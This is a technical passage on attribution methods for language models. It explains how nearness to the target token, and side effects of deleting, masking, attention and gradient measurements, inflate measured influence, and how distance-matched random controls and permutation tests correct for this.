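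In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) studied four ordinary trained models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B), using shuffled words instead of random tokens. They moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that every word they counted appeared once at each of the ten positions. This kept differences between words from looking like differences between positions. For every layer, they used layer conductance, a gradient-based score, to measure how much the vector at each position contributed to the next prediction.

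They did this for eight natural texts (two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three texts from scientific abstracts) and for one of the stories with all its words shuffled. The average correlation between the profiles of different texts, including the shuffled one, was above 0.99 in every layer of every model. In the shuffled story, the last word of a window has no special grammatical or topical connection to the word that follows, yet recent positions had the same advantage. The main patterns also held in 50-word windows.

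Rahimi and colleagues reasonably conclude that the profiles reflect the model and not the input, but this doesn't explain how the model acquired them. All four models had already been trained on natural language, in which recent words usually matter most, and this training may lead them to favor recent words in any text. The shuffled story therefore can't show that the architecture alone produces the preference. The correlations also call for some caution, because two ten-point profiles with one tall peak in the same place will correlate strongly even if the other nine points differ somewhat.

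The share of attribution at recent positions grew steadily with depth. The last two of the ten positions had 30 to 40 percent of the total in the early layers, where an even split would give them 20 percent. In the final layer, almost all of it was at the last position. Some of this growth is unavoidable because the model makes its prediction from the last token's vector, so by the end of the network everything it uses from earlier words must already be in that vector. Layer conductance credits the position where information is stored at each layer, which may not be the word it came from, so the growth doesn't mean that earlier words lost influence on the prediction.

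The profiles also differed by type of word. In most layers, the importance of function words depended more on being near the target than that of content words did. Content words kept more of their importance at the beginning of the window. Position alone therefore can't explain the whole pattern. The difference would be expected if function words mainly serve grammatical links between nearby words.

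### Why a control must deal with both causes

The evidence that language is a cause is strong in outline, since mutual information falls with distance both in theory and in real text, although the measured curves are for characters. The direct path at distance 1 and the penalty in ALiBi are certain, because they are built into the models. The gradual fall from distance 2 outwards in a trained RoPE model is harder to divide between language and architecture, because it depends on heads that learned from language to attend locally, using mechanisms in the architecture. Training the same architecture on shuffled text and measuring how much of the fall remains could separate the two, but none of these studies did this.

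A researcher who corrects for only one cause will still mistake nearness for importance. Suppose that, at distance 2, ordinary text has an average influence of 0.50 and shuffled text has 0.15 (both numbers are invented). If a method picks a source at that distance with an influence of 0.50, subtracting the shuffled-text profile leaves 0.35, which makes the source look important even though it is exactly average for its distance. The 0.35 is real influence, but almost any ordinary text in that position would have it. A correction based only on the statistics of a body of text has the opposite flaw, because it omits the direct path and everything else the model adds.

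Comparing the source with other natural text at the same distance, in the same model, accounts for both causes even when their sizes are unknown. Where possible, the comparison text should also be a similar distance from the start of the context, because the causal mask gives early tokens extra routes to the prediction, and matching distance from the target doesn't account for these.

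## How do the methods of measurement favour nearby text?

Recent text has more influence on a model's output because of properties of both the language and the model, but a method of measurement can exaggerate that advantage or create one where none exists. Removing text to measure its influence has side effects, such as broken grammar, which may be larger when the text is close to the target. Attention weights and gradients don't require removing anything, but they can favour positions at the beginning or end of the text.

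### Deleting, masking and replacing words

Suppose a model has to continue "She took a job in San", with "Francisco" as the target and "San" as the source. The probabilities are invented.

| What happens to "San" | Text before the target | Probability of "Francisco" | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She took a job in San | 0.60 | |
| Deletion | She took a job in | 0.0003 | 7.60 |
| Masking | She took a job in (placeholder) | 0.006 | 4.61 |
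| Replacement | She took a job in Los | 0.00006 | 9.21 |

"San" is very influential in predicting "Francisco" whether it is deleted, masked or replaced, but replacement gives it twice the influence that masking does. Deleting "San" puts "in" next to "Francisco", and English text almost never contains "in Francisco". Masking keeps the other words in position, but the model has to predict the next token from a symbol that may never have appeared in its training. Replacing "San" with a real word avoids both problems, but "Los" makes "Angeles" very likely, so part of the drop in the probability of "Francisco" comes from adding "Los".

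The influence of "San" on "Francisco" comes mostly from completing a name, which has little to do with why the model chose this city. Suppose an earlier sentence says that she wanted to live near the Golden Gate Bridge. Removing this sentence lowers the probability of "San" after "in" from 0.10 to 0.02, and that of "Francisco" after "San" from 0.60 to 0.40. The sentence's influence on "Francisco" is log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, far below that of "San", but its influence on the whole name is log(0.060/0.008) = 2.01. Treating "Francisco" as a separate target therefore leaves out most of the distant sentence's effect and makes "San", the word right next to the target, a very strong source.

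Names cause the same problem when they are sources, because removing half of a name leaves a fragment. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes a software library that lets users group closely related words, such as a city and its state, and remove them together.

Deletion also changes distances. Every token before the deleted one moves one place closer to the target, while those after it stay at the same distance. In the locksmith sentence, deleting "a" moves all seven other words, and deleting "Maria" moves none. The move from distance 2 to distance 1 is also a much bigger relative change than the move from 501 to 500. Deleting a nearby source therefore disturbs the measurement most. This does not always favour nearby sources, because the words that move closer may partly make up for the deleted one.

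*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) gives a small example from a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. Deleting the word "is" raised the attention between the words on either side of it to 0.12, while replacing it with a placeholder for unknown words raised that attention to only 0.08.

Placeholders make the input unnatural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, removed 10 to 50 percent of the tokens in film-review sentences and counted how many of the altered inputs were less likely under the model than 99 percent of the original sentences. About 1 percent of unaltered sentences would fail this test. They tested an off-the-shelf Gemma-2b chat model and a Gemma-2b they had trained further on the review task. The ranges cover three attribution methods for choosing which tokens to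 remove.

| How the tokens were removed | Unnatural inputs, off-the-shelf model | Unnatural inputs, further-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Mask placeholder | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Unknown-word placeholder | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Blocking attention to them | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Rewriting by another model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

Blocking attention leaves the text unchanged, yet most of the inputs still failed the test on the off-the-shelf model. This result is also relevant to the attention suppression that Bogdan and colleagues used on reasoning traces, although removing one sentence from a long trace is a much milder change than removing up to half the tokens of a short review. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) report in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that the distortion grows strongly with the share of the input removed. In one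 of their examples, blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed a model's diagnosis from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible.

These figures average over the positions of the removed tokens, so they don't show whether the distortion is worse near the target, but there are good reasons to expect that it is. A placeholder at distance 1 replaces the token whose vector the prediction comes from, while attention heads can give little weight to a placeholder 500 tokens back. Deleting a nearby word can also break the target's own sentence, whereas deleting a distant word breaks an earlier one.

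Rewriting looks best in the table, but replacement has its own bias. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) proposed using a second model to suggest words for the gap and averaging the result over the suggestions. This was meant to fix an older method that replaced a token with zeros and gave high scores to punctuation and words like "to". But if the second model puts "Francisco" back after "San" 95 percent of the time, the average includes only 5 percent of the effect of a real change. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Double Trouble* that a highly predictable word always gets a score near zero, however important it is. On three datasets, they found no evidence that the method was better than leave-one-out.

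A linear model shows why no replacement is neutral. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of two inputs. The first has weight 2 and value 1, and the second has weight 0.5 and value 10. Setting an input to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, which is 2 for the first and 5 for the second, so the second seems more important. Adding 1 to an input changes the output by its weight, so the first seems more important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for linear models. They also found that the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels.

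### Repeated information

Removing either copy of a repeated fact may have little effect, but one copy may lose more credit than the other. Suppose a document states a project's budget twice, once 400 tokens before the target and once 20 tokens before it. The target is the budget figure, and the probabilities are again invented.

| Copies in the context | Probability of the target |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
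| Near copy only | 0.89 |
| Far copy only | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing the far copy gives an influence of log(0.90/0.89) = 0.01, and removing the near copy gives 0.06. Removing both gives 2.89, about forty times the sum of the two separate influences.

Redundancy lowers the measured influence of both copies, so it doesn't necessarily favour the near one. The near copy scores higher here because it can replace the far copy better than the far copy can replace it, which is plausible whenever a model uses recent text more reliably. If each copy could fully replace the other, both would have a measured influence of zero.

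*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this extreme case for groups of cooperating AI programs. When every program has a clone, removing any one program changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives none of them credit.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, handles duplicates better. It is a source's average contribution when the sources are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the budget example, the far copy contributes log(0.85/0.05) = 2.83 if it is added first and 0.01 if it is added second, so its average is 1.42. The near copy's average is 1.47. The two copies therefore have almost equal influence by the Shapley value, whereas leave-one-out gave the near copy five times the influence of the far one.

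The drawback is the amount of computation, since an exact calculation needs a result for every possible subset of sources. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents, considers this feasible only for small numbers of documents, such as six. It also notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, so repetition is common in the kind of context people most often want to attribute.

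In a reasoning trace, a passage near the conclusion may exist only because the model read an earlier step and restated it. Leave-one-out removes the earlier step but keeps the restatement, so unlike resampling, it misses the effect that the earlier step has through the restatement. A low leave-one-out score for an early step therefore doesn't show that the model would have reached the same conclusion without it.

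### Attention weights and gradients

A token's value vector is the information that a head takes from the token before weighting. A sink with a weight of 0.60 and a value vector of length 0.05 contributes a vector of length 0.03. An ordinary token with a weight of 0.10 and a value vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.10, more than three times as long. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that models with sinks learn value vectors near zero for them, so attending to them changes almost nothing.

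Because the first token is often a sink, raw attention tends to exaggerate the start of the text rather than the end. If sinks take 60 percent of a model's attention, as they did in Oskin's census, excluding them multiplies each remaining token's share by 2.5. This removes the first token from the profile but doesn't change the ratio between the shares of near and far tokens.

Excluding sinks is not always safe, because some of them pass on information. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. In models where every layer can attend to the whole context, image sinks took 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the output's magnitude. In Gemma-4, many layers attend only to a limited window and can't reach the usual sink in the text. The image sinks there had value vectors of ordinary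 size, and the model depended on them. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions.

Gradients can also peak at the ends of a text, largely regardless of its content. In *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined two embedding models, which turn a document into a single vector so that a search engine can compare it with a query. They used 3,131 query-document pairs in which the relevant passage was near the middle of the document. They measured how much a small change in each token's vector affected the similarity between document and query.

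For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the gradient peaked extremely high at the start, fell sharply and then spiked at the last token. This model represents the whole document by the last token's final vector (last-token pooling), and Zeng and colleagues conjecture that this causes the spike at the end. For NV-Embed-v2, which averages over the tokens instead, the gradient was low over the first fifth of the document and rose from the middle to the end. The gradients were therefore highest at the ends of the document, although the relevant passage was in the middle.

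In search tests, Qwen3-Embedding-8B was better at finding information near the start of documents and NV-Embed-v2 at finding it near the end, so the gradients may partly reflect real positional biases. Zeng and colleagues describe the analysis as correlational and say confirming it would require removing or moving tokens. The same spike could appear when a researcher uses gradients to attribute a language model's next token, though some of it would reflect the real direct path from the last token to the prediction.

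### Tests of attribution methods

One way to detect a positional preference is to give an attribution method texts in which no position should matter. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no token could help predict the label. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, a second contained only full stops and commas, and a third contained different punctuation marks in random order. They used BERT and the newer ModernBERT, which both read text in both directions. For each sequence, they recorded which position an attribution method scored highest.

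They measure position bias as the Jensen–Shannon distance between these counts and an even spread over the 20 positions. The distance is 0 for an even spread and can reach 1. The table gives the results for three of the six methods they tested, with the three datasets in the order above. LIME, like ContextCite, fits a simple model to the effects of removing random sets of words.

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
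|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39, 0.53, 0.44 | 0.24, 0.66, 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15, 0.11, 0.23 | 0.07, 0.16, 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.15, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 |
| Average of all six methods | 0.21, 0.31, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.31, 0.06 |

The plain gradient was the most biased method in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Its bias was mostly towards the end of the text with BERT, but strongly towards the first token with ModernBERT on the full stops and commas. Kamp and colleagues also ran two standard checks of attribution quality, which remove either the top-scoring token or everything else and measure the change in the prediction. Both gave values near zero for every method, and neither showed that the gradient was the most biased.

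They then trained the same models to recognise sentences about causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the test included all six orders of each set. If a method always picks the sentence with the strongest signal, it will pick each position a third of the time. With BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in the non-causal texts. The bias was generally smaller with ModernBERT, though on the causal texts it ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP.

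Kamp and colleagues attribute the bias to the methods, because the tasks gave the models no reason to prefer any position. This is slightly overstated, since a model trained on random labels can still learn to depend more on some positions than others. But the six methods disagreed about the same trained models, so the models' own preferences can't easily explain all of the bias. Because these classifiers don't predict a next token, the experiment measures a preference for position, not for nearness to a target.

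Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested seven existing methods on language models. They hid a short message containing a password in a long irrelevant text and ended the prompt with a question about the password. They measured the share of each method's total score that went to the relevant text, defined as the instructions, the message and the question. The table shows results for Mistral-7B, with the ratios calculated from their figures. ABO, their own method, adjusts the attention each token receives to make the target more likely and scores tokens by the size of the adjustment.

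| Method | Relevant share, 1,000 tokens | Relevant share, 10,000 tokens | Ratio to an even split, 1,000 tokens | Ratio to an even split, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 7.2% | 0.72% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 6.3 | 21.4 |

AT2 gave 80 percent of its score to irrelevant text in contexts of 1,000 tokens and 94 percent in contexts of 10,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods break down in long contexts. The totals support this, but the longer contexts also have ten times as many irrelevant tokens, and their small scores add up. Compared with an even split of the score across all tokens, AT2 picked out the relevant text better at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000. The decline is serious for someone who adds up scores over whole passages,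 but less so for someone who looks only at the highest-scoring tokens.

The test also can't detect a preference for nearby text, because the question counts as relevant and comes right before the target. A rule that gave its entire score to the last few tokens would achieve 100 percent without giving any to the password. Counting only the score on the hidden message, separately for each depth at which it was hidden, would test for this preference directly.

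### What a matched control cancels

A matched control is another source at the same distance that is removed in the same way. Subtracting its measured influence from the source's cancels any side effect that is equal for both. Suppose that, at some distance, a placeholder lowers the target's log probability by 0.10 whatever it replaces, and that breaking a phrase lowers it by a further 0.30 for the source, which is half of a name, but by only 0.05 on average for the controls.

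| | Source | Average control |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the lost information | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Effect of the placeholder | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Effect of the broken phrase | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Measured influence | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The difference in measured influence is 0.55, but the difference in information is only 0.30. The placeholder's effect cancels out, but 0.25 of the broken phrase's effect remains and makes the source look more important than it is.

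Redundancy can make the source seem less important than ordinary text at the same distance if the context restates the source but not the controls. With attention scores, a comma that acts as an attention sink will stand out from ordinary words at the same distance even if it passes on no information. A gradient spike that is the same for every last token would cancel out if the controls are also last tokens.

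Subtraction also requires the side effect to add a fixed amount. If a method instead doubles every score near the target, a source score of 0.50 and a control score of 0.20 become 1.00 and 0.40, and the difference grows from 0.30 to 0.60. Dividing the source's score by the control's gives 2.5 in both cases.

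## How is a distance-matched random control built?

To build a distance-matched random control, a researcher takes a source that an attribution method picked, randomly draws other sources at about the same distance, removes each source in the same way, and compares their influence with the picked source's. Most of the work is deciding which sources are comparable. The researcher should decide this before looking at any influence values, because someone who knows the results can easily choose distance bins that make the method look better than it is.

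### Choosing comparable sources

The first step is to choose the unit, which can be a token, a sentence or a longer passage. If the unit is longer than one token, it also needs a rule for measuring its distance from the target. Suppose two sentences both end 5 tokens before the target, but one is 8 tokens long and the other is 30. If a token at distance d has influence 1/d, the average influence per token is 0.13 in the short sentence and 0.07 in the long one, because the long sentence extends to distance 34. The long sentence still has twice the total influence. Matching on the distance of the last token therefore works only if the sentences are also similar in length.

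The next step is to list the eligible sources, meaning those the method could have picked. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a language model's uncertainty about multiple-choice answers to single tokens, counts a token as eligible if it belongs to the question or the answer options and contains a letter or digit. This excludes punctuation, formatting labels and padding. For each question, it compares the highest-ranked token with 20 positions drawn at random from the whole list. These positions don't have to be in the same part of the prompt as the highest-ranked token, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a token's content from that of its location.

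Researchers should exclude attention sinks from both the method's picks and the controls. If they exclude sinks only from the controls, a method that picks sinks will seem to have found tokens that receive unusually high attention.

The picked sources shouldn't serve as controls for themselves or for each other. In XU-RS, the highest-ranked token can be drawn as one of its own random controls. With 40 eligible tokens, this shrinks the expected difference by only a fortieth, but in a narrow bin of 5 tokens it would shrink the difference by a fifth.

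If influence falls off as 1/d, the nearest source in a bin spanning distances a to b has b/a times the influence of the furthest. Bins can therefore widen in proportion to distance without increasing this ratio. The bins 16–20, 80–100 and 400–500 all have a ratio of 1.25, although the last is twenty times as wide as the first. Close to the target, keeping the ratio within 1.25 requires a separate bin for each distance from 1 to 4.

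### Matching length and token type

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, show how length can matter even for single words. They put 800 words from 16 categories into 150 questions and measured how far each word moved a model's answer from the average over all the words. Rare words and words with specific meanings, such as the names of famous people, moved it more. But models tend to split such words into more tokens, and a word with more tokens might have a larger effect whatever it means.

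To test the effect of length, Cho and colleagues repeated the experiments with only the words that a model splits into exactly two tokens. They chose two because that left many words in every category. The results agreed with the original ones, so length alone doesn't explain the pattern.

However, a restriction like this can change what the categories contain. Their list of prepositions includes "in" and "on", which are normally single tokens, and phrases such as "because of" and "due to", so the two-token prepositions are probably mostly phrases. Drawing controls of the same length as each picked source avoids this problem because it keeps sources of every length in the comparison.

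The researcher also has to match lengths separately for each model, since models split text into tokens differently. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) compares pairs of prompts with exactly the same number of tokens, both in total and in each answer option. It checks the counts separately for each model and uses 30 pairs for Pythia-2.8B and 20 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Token type and rarity can mislead in the same way as length. *TAME* (2026), which scores tokens in a model's training data instead of its context, found that high-scoring tokens often belonged to a style of unwarranted certainty. In Llama, words in this style were 2.4 times as common among the top-scoring tokens as they usually are. But the scores also correlated at 0.68 with how unpredictable a token was. With a control for rarity, the median ratio for such words in Qwen, the other model, fell to 1.10, where 1 means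 no excess.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the vectors that a model uses to score possible next tokens reflect word categories such as animals. One of its controls repeats the test on random sets of tokens to check whether properties such as frequency, length and token class explain the result.

Matching on more properties splits the sources into smaller groups. Twelve distance bins, three lengths and five token types make 180 combinations, so 512 tokens would leave fewer than three per combination on average. When there are too few controls, it makes sense to relax the match on type or length before the match on distance, because distance is the confound the control is meant to remove.

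Matching on type also narrows what the comparison tests. If the controls for "keys" in the locksmith sentence are ordinary words, it tests whether "keys" has more influence than ordinary text at that distance. If they are all nouns, it tests whether "keys" has more influence than other nouns. A method that works by finding nouns would pass the first test but might fail the second.

### Drawing the controls and comparing them

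For each picked source, the researcher draws K controls at random from the matching bin. If influence within a bin has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the controls' average is 0.13 for K = 5, 0.07 for K = 20, and 0.03 for K = 100. Additional controls help only if they are as comparable as the first ones. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* describes the same trade-off in medical research, where matching more people to each patient improves precision but may bring in people who resemble the patient less.

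The controls then need the same intervention as the picked source, including the same placeholder if there is one. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses a padding symbol as the placeholder in one of its tests, which keeps the text's length and every other token's distance unchanged. It avoids symbols that mark the beginning or end of a text because they can act as attention sinks.

If I is the influence of the picked source and C is the average influence of its K controls, then

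excess influence = I − C

lift = I / C.

If a word has no advantage beyond its distance, its expected excess is 0 and its lift is about 1. In the locksmith sentence, "keys" has an influence of 3.00 at distance 5. The words at distances 4 and 6 have influences of 0.11 and −0.05, so C is 0.03, the excess is 2.97 and the lift is 100. If the influence at distance 6 were −0.15 instead, C would be −0.02 and the lift would be −150, but the excess would only rise to 3.02. Excess is therefore the safer measure for influence, which can be negative or close to zero.

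Lift suits attention weights because they are never negative. Oskin uses it to measure how strongly the heads of Mistral-7B attend to a token that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token. With all heads pooled, such a token gets 1.71 times the average attention at its distance. If the token before the current one also matches, the lift is 3.80. Counting only tokens at least 65 places back changes neither figure by more than 1, so the preference isn't limited to nearby repetitions.

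Some studies remove all the picked sources together. Each control must then also be a set of sources removed together, with the same number from each distance bin as the picked set. Averaging the effects of single controls isn't enough, because when passages are redundant, the effects of removing them separately don't sum to the effect of removing them together. Proietti and colleagues matched their random words only on the size of the set, which leaves any difference in distance uncorrected.

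Whether the picks form a cluster can also matter. Deleting seven neighbouring tokens can remove a whole phrase that would usually stay recognisable if the deletions were scattered. Genetics has a similar problem with features that occupy stretches of a genome. *The Genomic HyperBrowser* moves such stretches to random places but keeps their lengths and the gaps between them. In its example, a random model that ignores the dependence between neighbouring positions gives smaller p-values, which may lead to false positives.

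### A worked example

In this invented example, a method picks ten tokens from a 512-token context, and the researcher has measured the influence of every token.

| Distance | Tokens | Picked | Average influence, picked | Average influence, not picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 16 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 17–64 | 48 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 65–512 | 448 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The average influence of the picks is

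(7 × 0.44 + 2 × 0.13 + 1 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.339.

A uniform control draws from all 502 unpicked tokens, whose average influence is

(9 × 0.40 + 46 × 0.10 + 447 × 0.02) / 502 = 0.034.

By this comparison, the picked tokens have 9.9 times the usual influence. But 89 percent of the unpicked tokens are in the furthest band, while 70 percent of the picks are in the nearest. A bin-matched control takes seven tokens from the nearest band, two from the middle one and one from the furthest, so its expected influence is

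(7 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.02) / 10 = 0.302.

The ratio is now 1.12, and the picks' average excess influence is 0.037, down from 0.305 with the uniform control. Distance accounts for 0.268 of the original gap, or 88 percent, and everything else accounts for the remaining 12 percent.

This calculation needs no random draws, because weighting each band's average by the number of picks in that band gives the average that repeated draws would approach. If the researcher hasn't measured every token, random draws save computation, because the researcher only has to run the model for the picks and the drawn controls.

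The example also shows why the control average should exclude the picks. The average influence of all 16 tokens in the nearest band is 0.4175. Using this figure as the control would reduce the excess in that band from 0.04 to 0.0225, because seven of the 16 tokens are picks.

The overall ratio of 1.12 is the picks' average influence divided by the controls' average. Averaging the picks' individual ratios instead gives 1.28, because the single distant pick has a ratio of 2.5 even though its excess is only 0.03. Both calculations are legitimate, but the second gives much more weight to sources with very little influence, so a paper should state which one it uses.

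### When the bins are too wide

Matching by bin removes the effect of distance only if the picks and the controls lie at similar distances within each bin. Suppose a token at distance d has an influence of exactly 1/d, whatever its content, and a method picks the tokens at distances 1 to 7. In a bin that covers distances 1 to 16, the only controls left are at distances 8 to 16. The picks have an average influence of 0.370 and the controls 0.088, a ratio of 4.2 that is due entirely to distance. This is residual confounding, the part of a confound that remains after an imperfect correction.

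The ratio of 1.12 in the worked example could have the same cause. Under a 1/d profile, a token at distance 10 has 1.1 times the influence of a token at distance 11. The method could therefore produce the whole advantage by picking tokens only slightly nearer than the controls in each band.

Grouping conventions from other fields can fail badly here. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* reports a well-known finding that dividing people into five equal-sized groups removes over 90 percent of the bias from each measured characteristic. Dividing a 512-token context into five equal groups would put distances 1 to 102 in the nearest group. With the same seven picks, the controls would then lie at distances 8 to 102, and the ratio would be 13.5.

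Compared with a uniform control, the five groups reduce the difference in average distance by 80 percent, from 256 tokens to 51, but reduce the difference in average influence by only about 5 percent. This is because influence changes most over the first few tokens, which are all in one group.

The table compares the wide bin with three remedies, again with influence of exactly 1/d and picks at distances 1 to 7.

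| Method | What it compares the picks with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One bin, 1–16 | Tokens at distances 8–16 | 4.2 |
| Bins 1, 2, 3–4 and 5–8 | The token at distance 8, for the picks at 5–7 only | 1.4 |
| Exact matching | Tokens at distances 1–7 from other targets | 1.0 |
| Regression of log influence on log distance | A line fitted to distances 8–16 and extended to 1–7 | 1.0 |

Narrower bins reduce the bias, but they leave four of the seven picks, the four closest to the target, without a control. The result then applies only to the other three, so a study should report how many picks it couldn't match.

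Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, study tests of whether two variables are related after accounting for a third, the confounder. The tests shuffle data within bins of the confounder. Finer bins control for the confounder more closely, but may leave too few observations in each bin to detect a real effect. Earlier theory suggested about n^(2/5) bins for n observations, or about 12 for 512 sources. Chen and colleagues show that bins can be as small as pairs of neighbouring observations with only a limited loss of power, if the data change smoothly with the confounder.

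That condition is plausible far from the target. If influence falls off as 1/d, it differs by 1 percent between distances 101 and 102, but by a factor of 2 between distances 1 and 2, so even a pair is too wide a bin there. A pair is also informative only if the method picked exactly one of its members. With the picks at distances 1 to 7, the only such pair is 7 and 8.

Exact matching removes the distance confound, but it requires more than one target, because a single target has only one token at each distance. The researcher pools many targets and compares tokens picked at a given distance, such as 3, with unpicked tokens at the same distance from other targets. This works only at distances where the method sometimes leaves a token unpicked. A method that always picks the adjacent token, for example, leaves no controls at distance 1. The targets should also be at similar positions in their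 texts, so that the picked and control tokens are matched on distance from the start of the text.

Pooling introduces differences between the targets themselves. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, disturbed either the early or the late layers of language models and measured how accurately the models still predicted the token three places ahead. In Qwen2.5-7B, the early layers seemed to matter more for maths solutions than for Wikipedia articles, with a contrast of +0.025 in accuracy. The positive contrast came entirely from whitespace targets, which made up 8.1 percent of the targets in the maths solutions and 2.5 percent in Wikipedia. Without them, the contrast was −0.025. Controls from other targets should therefore also match the type of target.

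Li and colleagues then checked whether the whitespace result depended on position. They first divided each text into quarters, but whitespace in the two collections could still lie at different positions within a quarter. So they used tenths and weighted the maths results to match the positions of whitespace in Wikipedia, with the same kind of weighting as in the worked example. The whitespace contrast remained large, at 0.45, 0.63 and 0.79 in the three models.

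Regression uses all the distances at once instead of dividing them into groups. If influence is proportional to d^−α, where d is distance, log influence falls in a straight line as log distance grows. A researcher can fit this line to the unpicked sources and check whether the picks lie above it. In the 1/d example, the line fits perfectly and the picks do not lie above it.

But this result depends on the assumed shape. If the token at distance 1 had an influence of 2 instead of 1, because of the direct path to the prediction, the same line would give a ratio of 1.4 even if content had no effect. Zero and negative influences also have no logarithm. Regressing unlogged influence on log distance avoids this, but in the 1/d example it would make the picks seem 0.17 more influential than distance predicts, because a straight line fitted to distances 8–16 isn't steep enough for the tokens nearest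 the target.

A sensible combination is to match distances exactly near the target, use narrow bins further out, and apply regression only within those bins. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* likewise describes using regression within groups to remove the imbalance that remains after grouping. Within a bin such as 80 to 100 tokens, almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line, so the shape chosen for the regression curve has little effect.

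### Checking the balance

After matching, a balance check compares the distances of the picks and the controls. Equal average distances aren't enough, because the two groups can still differ in influence. Picks at distances 1 and 15 and controls at 7 and 9 both average 8, but if influence is inversely proportional to distance, the picks have 4.2 times the influence of the controls.

A better check uses the proximity profile, L(d), estimated from many targets. The researcher averages L(d) over the distances of the picks, then over those of the controls, and divides the first average by the second. This gives the ratio that distance alone would produce. In the wide-bin example it is 0.370 / 0.088 = 4.2, which accounts for the entire measured ratio. If the match is good, this ratio is close to 1, and in any case it should be much closer to 1 than the measured ratio is. The same comparison is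 worth making for source length and token type.

The researcher can also repeat the analysis with narrower bins. In the 1/d example, the ratio falls from 4.2 with a bin of 1–16 to 3.0 with a bin of 1–8, and to 1.4 with the bins in the table. If the ratio keeps falling as the bins shrink, distance probably explains at least part of it. Some of the change may come from losing picks that no longer have controls, so the researcher should also recompute the wide-bin ratio for only the picks that remain. In the example, these are the picks at distances 5 to 7. Their wide-bin ratio is 1.9, which narrower bins still reduce to 1.4.

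### Could the difference be chance?

A permutation test estimates how often random choice would do as well as the method. If K random draws from the matching bins produce b results at least as large as the method's, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + K).

If 3 of 99 draws give a value at least as large as the method's selection does, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. Adding 1 to both counts includes the method's selection as one of the possible draws, so p can never be zero.

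Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the common shortcut b/K is wrong. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, it gives a false positive 9.5 percent of the time. The problem is worse when there are many tests. In their example, 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove these false positives.

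The number of draws also limits how small p can be. With 20 draws, the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048. In one experiment, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, about 63. A permutation test would then need p below 0.0008, which requires at least 1,259 draws per test.

When the method picks several sources from one bin, the random sets for the p-value should come from all eligible sources in the bin, including the picked ones. The average used for excess influence, by contrast, leaves the picked sources out. In the worked example, the nearest band has 16 tokens, seven of them picked. Any two random sets of seven drawn from the nine unpicked tokens share at least five, so their averages vary only about a third as much as the difference between the picked and unpicked averages would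 vary by chance. The p-value would then be far too small. Shuffling the label "picked" among all 16 tokens gives the correct variation.

A permutation test can't detect residual confounding. In the 1/d example, the seven picks have the highest average influence of any seven tokens in the bin. There are 11,440 ways to choose seven tokens from 16, so a test over all of them would give a p-value of 1/11,440, or about 0.00009, even though content has no effect. The test correctly rejects random choice within the bin, but it doesn't show whether the method used anything besides distance.

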